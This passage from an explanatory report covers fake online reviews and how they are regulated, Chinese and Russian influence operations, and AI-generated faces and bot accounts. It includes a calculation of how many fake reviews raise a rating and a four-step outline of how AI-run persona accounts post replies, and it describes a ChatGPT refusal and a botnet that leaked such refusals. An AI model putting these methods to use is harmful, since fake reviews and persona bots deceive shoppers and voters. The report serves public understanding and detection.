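five-star reviews to reach a target of T. Here that is 20 × 0.45 / 0.75 = 12. Amazon weights its ratings instead of taking a simple average, so the real number will differ a little.

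Sellers with few reviews get the most for their money. A seller with 20 reviews averaging 3.8 needs 12 five-star fakes to reach 4.25, while a seller with 200 reviews at the same average needs 120. Higher targets also cost more, and raising the first seller's average to 4.75 would take 76 fakes. If Amazon later removed five of the original 12, the average would drop to 4.11, still well above 3.8.

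The products in the Facebook groups cost $33 on average. The seller recovers most of each refund from Amazon as the proceeds of the sale, so a review costs the seller only the stock, Amazon's fees, the tax and PayPal's charge. If these come to half the price, twelve reviews cost about $200. Using a language model to write the reviews would save the seller almost nothing, because the reviewers already write them as part of the deal and the money goes on purchases by twelve established accounts.

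Those accounts are hard to fake because each needs a delivery address, a payment method and some years of believable shopping. Few people are willing to hire theirs out, so sellers who buy reviews have to use the same fairly small pool of reviewers. A researcher explaining the detection method in Nautilus described mapping which accounts reviewed which products. On that map, products with bought reviews form unusual clusters, which identify them with high accuracy. The map doesn't depend on how well a reviewer or a chatbot writes.

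Easily generated text matters more where nobody checks whether a reviewer bought the product, as on a company's own website or in a local business listing. In April 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, said that employees of TruHeight, a company that sells supplements marketed as making children taller, had written several thousand five-star customer reviews for the company's own site. A language model could have written those reviews for them.

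### How many reviews AI writes

Most of the available figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined about 30,000 reviews of best-selling Amazon products in 2025 and classified about 3% as AI-written. About 93% of those carried the "Verified Purchase" label, so if the classification is right, most of the AI-written reviews came from accounts that had bought the product. The Transparency Company, which sells software for finding fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of American home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged nearly 14% likely to be fake and was highly confident that 2.3 million, or about 3%, were at least partly written by AI.

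When a detector flags few reviews, the estimated share written by AI depends heavily on how often it wrongly flags human reviews. Suppose it flags 3% of all reviews and never misses AI text. If it wrongly flags 1% of human reviews, about 2% of all reviews are AI-written, and roughly a third of the flagged reviews are human-written. If it wrongly flags 3% of human reviews, there may be no AI reviews at all.

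Pangram advertises a false-positive rate of around one in 10,000, low enough to make such errors negligible. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested it independently in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) on texts that included product reviews. They found error rates close to zero, even for short passages. Two other commercial detectors did worse, and an open-source one did far worse. Pangram's 3% figure is therefore probably accurate for what it measures. Other vendors' numbers deserve less trust. The FTC took action against Workado for advertising its detector as 98% accurate when, according to the agency, testing on general text showed 53%, barely better than chance.

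An AI-written review may be honest, as when a customer who writes poor English asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint, and a paid reviewer may write a fake one by hand. Estimates of how many reviews are fake vary far more than counts of AI-written ones. Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) repeated an estimate that 42% of Amazon's reviews in the 2020 holiday season were fake, while research for the UK government in 2023 estimated 11% to 15% for common kinds of product. The two estimates used different definitions, and neither could be verified.

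### What the platforms remove

For 2024, the three companies gave these figures:

| Company | Reviews blocked or removed in 2024 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than 275 million | Suspected fakes, blocked before shoppers saw them |
| Google | More than 240 million | Reviews on Maps that broke any of its rules, including spam and abuse |
| Trustpilot | 4.5 million | Fakes, about 7.4% of the 61 million reviews submitted |

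Trustpilot's figure is the most useful because it comes with the total number of reviews. A rising count at Amazon or Google might mean more fraud, better detection or a growing business, and none of the three companies can count the fakes it missed. Amazon's figure also covers only the reviews it blocked before publication. The reviews in the Facebook study had passed that check, and Amazon took weeks to remove them.

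In July 2022 Amazon also sued review brokers, the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups that it accused of arranging reviews for money or free goods. The lawsuit targeted brokers because they are the scarce part of the market, but a broker can open another group about as easily as a troll farm can open another account.

### The American rule and its first cases

The FTC had long treated fake reviews as deceptive, but in August 2024 it voted 5–0 for a specific rule, which took effect on 21 October that year. A breach can now bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices:

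- writing, selling or buying reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, including AI-generated ones
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative
- publishing reviews by managers or staff who do not disclose the connection
- running a review site that claims to be independent but covers the owner's own products
- suppressing bad reviews, by threats or by withholding them while claiming to show them all
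- buying or selling fake followers, views and similar signals of popularity

A star rating without any text counts as a review. The refund deal on Facebook clearly falls under the second ban, since the seller pays only for five stars. But a platform that only hosts other people's reviews is not liable for the fake ones, so the rule puts pressure on Amazon's sellers but very little on Amazon itself.

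The FTC hardly used the rule for more than a year. By late December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency had alleged a breach in just one case, against Growth Cave, and that case was mainly about false promises of earnings. That month it also sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. The TruHeight case followed in April 2026. Besides the reviews by employees, the FTC alleged that the company gave customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews and used bots with invented profiles to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The fake reviews stayed up until at least November 2024, so the rule covered only their last few weeks. One of the owners told NutraIngredients that the company had fixed the problem about eighteen months earlier (*FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims*, 2026). The FTC imposed a judgment of $4 million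 and suspended all but $750,000 of it because the owners could not pay.

In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which advertised local repair businesses that did not exist. The complaint, as summarised by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, alleges that the company had no technicians and set up listings with nearby addresses and local phone numbers. The owner's relatives and staff allegedly gave the listings five-star reviews, using photographs of real people, and the company bought more reviews. More than 100,000 people paid it tens of millions of dollars, according to regulators' allegations reported by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. The government is seeking civil penalties under the rule, which it did not obtain from TruHeight. In a separate October suit, the FTC (2026) accused a government-impersonation scheme of using fake reviews,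 among other things.

National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) notes that no legitimate business would knowingly behave as the defendants in the spring cases allegedly did, and that ordinary companies are more likely to break the rule by accident. The next big case involved a well-known clothing retailer, Shein, which agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle an FTC suit. According to Richards's *Did you order from Shein?* (2026), the company's system allegedly approved four- and five-star reviews automatically if they contained certain helpful words, while lower-rated reviews with the same words went through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. Shein also allegedly left out reviews from people who had returned their purchases, so shoppers would have got a false picture even though the reviews they saw were genuine.

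Shein's $100 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also covers late deliveries, poor customer service and claims about cotton, so it is a poor guide to how much filtering reviews alone would cost a company. Shein told the Associated Press that the deal is not an admission of liability and that it disagrees with parts of the FTC's account (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*).

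### The Rytr case

The FTC also pursued Rytr, which sold an AI writing service with a "Testimonial & Review" option. A subscriber could type in a few words and get a detailed review. In its 2024 complaint, the agency said that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within a single month, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. It argued that such a tool had practically no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 for an order that barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

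A year later, with a new majority, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr by two votes to none. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for a review of past orders that held back AI, but the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rests mainly on a legal argument. American law can punish a company for giving others the means to deceive. The commissioners wrote that this has happened when the company supplies the deceptive material itself, when the product is deceptive by nature, and when the company knows or should know that its customer will use the product to deceive. They found that Rytr fitted none of these cases. The original complaint did not identify any review that had been published, and an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, had argued in dissent in 2024 that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils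 and word processors.

The argument about missing evidence is strong, because an agency that accuses a company of flooding the market with fake reviews should be able to produce one. The comparison with pencils is weaker. Rytr had a setting for writing testimonials, and a subscriber who generates thousands of reviews in a month has not tried thousands of products. A company that can see those numbers in its own records has some reason to know the reviews are fake. Even if the ban had stood, it would have achieved little, because any general chatbot will write a product review on request and Rytr did not supply the accounts or the purchases.

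The FTC said it would still pursue people who use AI to deceive. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the ten warning letters about reviews went out roughly half an hour after the Rytr announcement. The agency now pursues businesses that post or profit from fake reviews and does not target the writing software.

### The British law

The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect on 6 April 2025, makes it illegal to submit or commission a fake review, or one that conceals a payment. Unlike the American rule, it also requires businesses that publish reviews, such as Amazon, Google and Trustpilot, to take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to keep fakes out and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, can decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover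 without first going to court. The CMA gave businesses three months to adjust before it began enforcing the provisions on reviews.

The CMA had already been investigating Google and Amazon under older law, and both gave formal undertakings in 2025. Google agreed in January to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught using fake reviews, and to delete all reviews by people who repeatedly post fake ones. Amazon promised in June to penalise sellers who buy reviews, up to a ban from the site. Researchers tracking those 1,500 products in 2020 had not seen Amazon penalise such sellers.

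The Act also bans selling services that help traders submit or commission fake reviews. That wording might cover a British service like Rytr, depending on how the CMA and the courts read it.

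## Chinese networks from Spamouflage to the data-centre campaign, 2017–2026

The Chinese operation known as Spamouflage uses very large numbers of cheap accounts that hardly anyone believes, whereas Amazon sellers who cheat pay for a small number of believable ones. Platforms began removing Spamouflage accounts in 2019, and activity that closely resembles it was still appearing in late 2025. As far as anyone can tell, the operation has persuaded very few people, and it is unclear why it continues.

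### Spam as camouflage

The early targets were Chinese critics of the government. In *Tweeting through the Great Firewall* (2019), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes campaigns against the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui, the bookseller Gui Minhai, the lawyer Yu Wensheng and a group of protesting army veterans. Some YouTube channels that copied Guo's name and picture date from early 2017, though they do not all seem to have had the same owner.

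In June 2019, large protests began in Hong Kong against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and the accounts began attacking the protesters. That August, Twitter disclosed 936 accounts that it attributed to a state-backed operation, in *Information operations directed at Hong Kong* (2019). It had also suspended a looser network of about 200,000 accounts before they became very active. Many of these had been opened to replace accounts Twitter had suspended earlier. China blocks Twitter, so most of the operators used software to hide their location, but some connected from mainland addresses that the authorities had left unblocked. Ordinary users in mainland China normally have no such access, so these connections were the best public evidence of official involvement at the time.

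Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019), in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, used Twitter's data to find a cruder network on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. It posted attacks on Guo and the protesters among cat videos, landscapes and recipes. They nicknamed it "Spamouflage Dragon" because the spam camouflaged the political posts. One Facebook page posted recipes for onion fish fillet and steamed tofu rolls, followed by a video praising the Hong Kong police.

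The operators had bought or hijacked most of these accounts in a hurry and had not deleted the old posts. A YouTube channel under the name Michael Welsh had more than 796,000 views, nearly all for episodes of *The Good Life*, a British comedy from the 1970s. After more than two years without posting, it published a video on 9 June 2019 asking Hong Kong people to support the extradition law. That video got 45 views, and later ones averaged about 30. Four other accounts used copying software so badly written that it cut off each video after two seconds.

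In June 2020 Twitter (2020) disclosed another 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers, and said technical evidence connected them to the previous year's network. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* (2020), the core accounts had posted 348,608 tweets, or about 15 each. Most had few followers, and the amplifiers had even fewer. ASPI counts 28,991 accounts in the four sets of Chinese data that Twitter published, a total that excludes the amplifiers.

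Twitter blamed the Chinese state, but outside researchers were more cautious about Spamouflage itself. Graphika said in *Spamouflage Dragon Goes to America*, its report on the network's move to American topics, that it had not been able to connect the operation to the state. The main exception to the network's record of failure is in Graphika's later report *Spamouflage Breakout*, which describes posts starting to spread beyond the network's own fake accounts. If that success lasted, it was not visible on Facebook in 2023.

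### Meta's attribution in 2023

In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts. Its investigators began with public reports of an attack on a human-rights organisation and traced the same operation across more than 50 platforms and forums.

Much of their evidence came from the operators' working habits. Clusters of accounts in different parts of China kept office hours, posting in bursts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, Beijing time, with breaks for lunch and supper. Clusters hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers, often in the United States. Hundreds of accounts also posted identical comments that were supposed to be personal, with phrases beginning "I" or "we". A few comments included what looked like a serial number, probably because somebody had copied the text from a numbered list and forgotten to delete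 the number.

Announcing the takedown in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, Rosen (2023) said Meta had for the first time been able to tie the activity into one operation and link it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". That wording names no ministry or chain of command. Michigan Public's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest* (2023) notes that Meta gave no details of how it made the link, so readers in 2023 had to take the attribution largely on trust.

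The Pages had about 560,000 followers, but Meta believes that most of them were fake. The operators had apparently bought the Pages from spammers, who had filled them with accounts from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, countries the campaign was not trying to influence. One Page switched overnight from lingerie advertisements in Chinese to posts in English about riots in Kazakhstan. The campaign spent at least $3,500 on advertising, compared with about $100,000 by the Internet Research Agency. Real people who came across the posts often replied that the account was fake.

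As the big platforms got better at catching the accounts, the operators moved to smaller platforms. They would post an article on a local forum in Nigeria or Australia, where Meta could not delete it, then share the link on Facebook.

Chinese operations continued after the takedown, even on Meta's own services. By the third quarter Meta had removed five Chinese networks that year, more than from any other country, according to Rappler (2023). Renée DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the observatory found 81 China-linked accounts still active on X, formerly Twitter, after Meta had identified them. By then platforms had largely stopped sharing data with outside researchers.

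Old accounts were still available too. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes one in *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024). The account reposted technology news in 2011 and suddenly became active again in April 2024 with Chinese political messages. Vendors charge more for accounts of that age. DFRLab also found that vendors run accounts for particular audiences, such as sports or cryptocurrency fans, and keep them active with automatic reposts until they are sold.

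### "Cyber special operations"

The best inside view of the work comes from a ChatGPT account described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). OpenAI banned the account and linked it to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

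The reports described a large bureaucracy. According to one draft, 300 operators worked in the user's own province, and other drafts mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. The operators used thousands of accounts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 foreign platforms. The user counted millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones. Over time the reports listed more than 100 tactics, sorted by theme, from flooding conversations with irrelevant posts to putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

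The teams also used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and produce content. According to one monthly report, they had tried the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. They ran all three on their own machines, where a provider could not ban them. They used ChatGPT mainly to edit text, and OpenAI learned about the other work only because the user pasted documents describing it into ChatGPT.

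### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. She is now Japan's prime minister. The draft plan had six elements:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
- attack her position on immigration, partly by emailing Japanese politicians in the names of invented foreign residents
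- stir up complaints about the cost of living, using fake accounts and real Japanese internet users
- accuse her of far-right sympathies
- direct public anger at American tariffs
- spread cheerful posts about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing. At the end of the month the user came back with a status report to polish. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The report closely followed the earlier plan but left out Inner Mongolia, the subject of the original quarrel. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a hashtag, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont".

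OpenAI searched for the hashtag and found it in a small number of posts on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, from late October. Accounts posted it with cartoons tying Takaichi to nationalist groups and complaining about American beef. In November accounts posted the same cartoons with a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their own grammar. After Takaichi suggested that Japan could give military help if China attacked Taiwan, the accounts also criticised her in English.

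By 28 November no copy of the YouTube video had more than four views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no likes or replies, and the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv had been seen 108 times. OpenAI probably missed some of the campaign, because by the user's count platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. The refusal denied the operators help with editing their plan but did not stop them. The platforms' removals and the accounts' initial lack of followers seem to have mattered more.

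### What OpenAI could match to public posts

OpenAI compared several of the user's other claims with what anyone could see online. The results vary a great deal.

| Claim in the user's reports | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|
| A website published personal details of more than 20 dissidents as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | The same phrase in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 |
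| Operators spread false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, with an obituary and a gravestone | Voice of America's report of such posts, and an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary in August 2023 |
| Operators filed thousands of reports against the dissident Hui Bo on X and made dozens of copies of his account | A restriction on his account, and copies that outranked it in searches |
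| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky to pre-empt their arrival | Five accounts in Hui Bo's name, all opened on 5 December 2024 |
| 300 operators in one province, with similar teams elsewhere | Nothing |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident | Nothing |
| Operators forged documents from a US county court to get a platform to remove an account | Nothing |

The Takaichi hashtag is the strongest match. Almost nobody had used it when the user wrote about it, so the user must have been close to the campaign. Some of the other matches are weaker evidence, because a well-informed outsider could have described the fake obituaries, which Voice of America had reported in 2023, and the website, which OpenAI had exposed in 2024. In Hui Bo's case, OpenAI could see the restriction but not whether false reports had caused it.

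One X account connects the Takaichi campaign to the harassment of dissidents. In January 2025 it posted nine replies to Li Ying, a dissident better known as Teacher Li, insulting him and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. It was then inactive until 19 November, when it posted five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag.

The figures of 300 operators and 300 platforms come only from the user, who was writing a report for superiors and had reason to make the work sound extensive, so they may be too high. Police involvement is still very likely. Meta's finding in 2023 supports it, as does a case from the same year, cited by OpenAI, in which the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad and of hacking into their livestreams.

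### The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The people behind one group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments and pictures arguing that data centres built for AI were raising ordinary families' electricity bills.

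One request was for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a power grid operator pays generators in advance to be available when demand is highest. The campaign's operators based the strips on a real report in a regional newspaper, and fake accounts on X posted them next to links to genuine news. Most of what the accounts posted was fair comment. The auction had cleared at its price cap and still fallen short of the grid operator's reliability target, and TechSpot (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American electricity prices had risen 6.9% in a year. The posts were deceptive because American readers would have thought they came from other Americans with high electricity bills.

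OpenAI named the other group "Tech and Tariffs". One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. The operators asked for cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy, and specified that they show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data.

OpenAI put the activity at level 1 of the Breakout Scale and found no sign that it had spread beyond X. The company compares it to a 2022 campaign in which Spamouflage accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian mining company, over a rare-earths plant it planned in Texas, and later attacked two North American rare-earths companies. Rare earths were a priority in China's five-year plan at the time, as AI is in the next one. Competition in these priority industries is a reasonable guess at the motive, though OpenAI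 is itself a target of the accounts and has an interest in data centres being built.

Oddly, these operators used an American chatbot to attack American AI, although the police user's teams ran Chinese models on their own machines. OpenAI says it does not know why. It sees only operators who use ChatGPT, so it cannot tell which choice is more common.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. According to X's statement in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, 200 of these accounts (about 0.1%) posted about American AI and energy policy in ways that X thought might distort a "legitimate debate".

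X published a few screenshots but named no accounts or operators. It did not say how it knew the accounts were Chinese, how many people saw the posts, or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. DiResta asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation, and X has released nothing that answers this. Even good technical evidence that an account was run from China would not show that the government directed it.

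TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked for the posts in a Clemson archive that keeps data from accounts X has suspended. Linvill, who had earlier sorted the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts, searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had probably suspended the accounts before they gained any followers. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider.

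Linvill's search would have missed any of the 200 accounts that did not use the hashtag, so up to about 140 remain unexplained. But some of X's example posts had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, and Linvill considers the two operations clearly connected. If so, the best public evidence on who ran the data-centre accounts is OpenAI's, which points to a contractor with provincial clients, while X mainly added a much larger number.

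### How politicians used the finding

Politicians were blaming China for opposition to data centres well before X's announcement. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that in June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate Chinese manipulation of public opinion, and Republican leaders of a House committee wrote to the White House and the FBI with similar concerns. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said that places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda. Others claimed that China was funding local opposition groups, several of which denied it. Linvill told Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) that his team, which tracks influence campaigns, hadn't found much.

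Representative Anna Paulina Luna cited the 200,000 accounts from X's announcement and, as Webull reported, wrote that the country's divide was "largely manufactured by foreign countries like China". Her post did not mention that, as far as X has disclosed, 99.9% of the accounts had nothing to do with data centres.

The opposition to data centres is real and much larger than anything the accounts could have produced. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found 61% of Americans against new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in February and March, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). All the posts Linvill traced date from January, before the earlier survey, so they cannot explain the later rise. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had just frozen data-centre construction in his state, said he had listened to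 constituents and that China had nothing to do with it.

Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, points out that every report he has seen of Chinese propaganda on data centres came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. Elon Musk, who owns X, also owns AI businesses that depend on data centres. These interests don't make the findings false, and Linvill confirmed that the accounts existed. But the companies had a reason to publicise this campaign over others, so claims about its size need outside checking.

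DiResta compares the episode to some people on the American left dismissing opponents as "Russian bots" after 2016. In both cases, the accusation had more effect than the accounts. People went to a council meeting about their electricity bills, and a member of Congress attributed their views to a foreign government.

### Why it continues

One explanation is that the staff have to show their superiors that they are working. In one update, the police user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. This figure is among the more believable in the reports because it reflects poorly on the unit. A manager who counted posts and platforms would have been satisfied, even though the audience was too small to justify keeping the unit open.

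Nimmo, who led Graphika's 2019 investigation and then moved to Meta, wondered in Michigan Public's 2023 report whether the operators were trying to reach anyone or only wanted to show the people paying them how much they posted. The contractor behind the data-centre posts had the same incentive, because its clients were provincial governments in China that could not easily check what Americans thought.

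Operators outside China also produce many posts that get little engagement. In 2022 Twitter released 705,864 tweets from six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, three of them Chinese and three Iranian. According to DiResta, 592,333 of those tweets, or 84%, had no likes. Because accounts cost so little, operators lose little when their posts are ignored.

A second purpose is to intimidate dissidents. Fifty insults from strangers on X, or a notice of his own death, can intimidate a dissident even if nobody else reads them. The police user described sending terrorist images by direct message, targeting dissidents' mental health and, on one occasion, putting up posters near a critic's family home and then circulating photographs of them as if they were authentic. According to the reports, some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not confirm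 this, and Teacher Li and Hui Bo were both still active at the end of November 2025. This harassment may be the most harmful part of the operation, even though all of it would rank at or near the bottom of the Breakout Scale.

Fake accounts can also hide what other people are saying. In November 2022, as protests against China's Covid restrictions spread after a deadly apartment fire, Twitter searches for Chinese cities returned pages of escort advertisements. At one point suspected spam made up more than 95% of the latest results for "Beijing" in Chinese, according to an analysis cited in Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China*. Many of the accounts had been dormant for years. Spam like this can push news of the protests out of sight even if nobody reads it.

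In early 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that the Chinese government deliberately flooded the site with porn whenever there was political unrest. Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest* quotes his claim that China has "a pool of 5-10 million accounts" opened before X tightened its sign-up rules. That is at least 25 times the size of the farm X announced in August. Bier was replying to users who complained about search results, and The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* criticises how casually he made such a serious claim.

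A simpler explanation for at least some of the spam is that it was commercial advertising. In 2022 a reporter contacted one of the accounts advertising escorts and was asked where in Beijing the client was, according to Michigan Public (2022). DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) found more than 1,000 spam accounts in searches in mid-May 2024, when there was no comparable unrest, and traced some of their links to working gambling sites. The bots used the names of foreign cities because those cities have popular sports teams. Prostitution and gambling businesses that cannot advertise in China have their own reasons to fill the search results, and a government that wanted to bury news of a protest could hire the same vendors. Commercial and government-bought spam look identical from the outside, and only X has the login records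 that might distinguish them.

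## Fake accounts with AI-generated faces and posts, 2019–2026

Operators of fake accounts used AI to make profile pictures several years before they used it to write posts. Spamouflage mostly bought or hijacked accounts and kept whatever came with them, but an operator who opens new accounts needs a face for each one. A reverse image search may trace a stolen photograph to its real owner, whereas a generated face has no original to find.

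Early AI-generated faces were made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of AI models trained against each other. One model generates faces while the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, until the second can hardly do so. Researchers introduced the method in 2014, and by 2019 anyone could get a new face from a free website.

### Generated faces, 2019

In December 2019 Facebook removed 610 accounts, 89 Pages, 156 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts that promoted The BL ("Beauty of Life"), a pro-Trump media outlet. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* (Gleicher, 2019) linked the network to Epoch Media Group, an American media company, and to people in Vietnam working on its behalf. Some of the accounts used AI-generated profile photos to pose as Americans and posted The BL's material in groups they joined.

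DFRLab (2019) and Graphika, which had seen part of the network before the removal, counted dozens of AI-generated faces. Their researchers knew of no earlier large-scale use of such faces. The operators used AI only for the pictures. They used an ordinary scheduling tool for some of the posting and had opened some accounts in batches a few minutes apart. Other accounts used photographs from elsewhere online, and sometimes the sex of the person pictured did not match the account's name. In some of the groups, every administrator was fake.

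Snopes (2019) first reported on The BL network in October, identified hundreds of fake accounts in November, and on 13 December challenged Facebook to explain why it had not acted. Facebook announced a week later that it had removed the network. Its automated systems had already deleted many of the fake accounts, but the operators had kept going.

About 55 million accounts followed the network's Pages, the vast majority of them outside the United States. The generated faces probably attracted little of that audience. The network had spent up to $9.5 million on advertising, roughly 95 times as much as the Internet Research Agency, though the figure includes spending by authentic accounts that Facebook removed at the same time. The accounts with generated faces mainly ran groups and posted links.

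By 2022, according to LAist, generated faces had appeared in Russian and Chinese propaganda, in the harassment of activists and in marketing scams on LinkedIn, and people asked to tell them from real faces were right only about half the time. But GAN faces share flaws, such as eyes that always sit in the same place and strange ears or backgrounds, and investigators learned to look for them. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) describes the shift from GANs to diffusion models, which generate images from written descriptions and may make fakes harder to identify. The two networks described below that relied on language models for their posts mostly used stolen photographs rather than generated faces.

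### The fox8 botnet, 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, someone had connected it to more than a thousand Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found the accounts because the operator's software had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's refusals as ordinary tweets. These refusals usually contained the stock phrase "as an AI language model".

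Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, they judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But several of the suspicious accounts linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, whose name resembles that of a real news outlet. The researchers then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three sites.

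The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted original tweets, replies and retweets in similar proportions, and occasionally a selfie taken from somebody else's Instagram. ChatGPT wrote tweets and replies for them, and the bots sometimes talked to one another. The three websites copied articles from real publishers and showed pop-ups urging visitors to install suspicious software, so the operator was probably after money.

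The refusals show only part of what the operator asked for. Of the 1,205 that Yang and Menczer classified, 81% followed requests for harmful or hateful text, and another 12% followed requests for something the model could not do, such as opening a particular tweet. Harmless requests that the model fulfilled produced no refusals, so these percentages do not show that the botnet mostly posted abuse.

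The average account in the fox8 botnet had 74 followers, about 14 of them also in the botnet. Yang and Menczer did not measure views, but accounts that small reach few people unless somebody popular shares their posts. A standard bot detector rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human. Yang and Menczer think fox8 is probably the "tip of the iceberg", since other operators may be more careful.

### How an AI-run account works

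In general terms, the software behind an AI-run account repeats four steps:

1. It gives the language model a persona description, such as a retired nurse in Ohio who is angry about drug prices.
2. It monitors chosen topics, hashtags or well-known accounts and picks a post to answer.
3. It sends that post to the model, along with the persona and the line the operator wants to take, and the model writes a reply.
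4. It publishes the reply under the persona's name.

Once someone has set up the software, it can post replies without anyone reading them. The fox8 botnet posted the model's refusals because its operator had no check between generating a reply and posting it. When a refusal was about being unable to open a tweet, the software had probably sent the model a link instead of the tweet's text.

A simple account that posts AI-generated text keeps no record of its earlier posts, so it can contradict itself. More elaborate systems add memory and track which posts did well. An AI agent can also decide on its own which conversations to join, whom to follow and when not to post.

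### The Russian bot farm, 2024

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to its affidavits, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, led development of the bot farm's software from 2022. In early 2023, with the Kremlin's approval and funding, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation whose members could use the accounts.

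The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes Meliorator's control panel. It had a "souls" tab for the invented identities and a "thoughts" tab for the actions an operator could assign to them, such as liking a post or commenting on it with a video. The operator chose a type of persona, and the software filled in the location, politics and life story.

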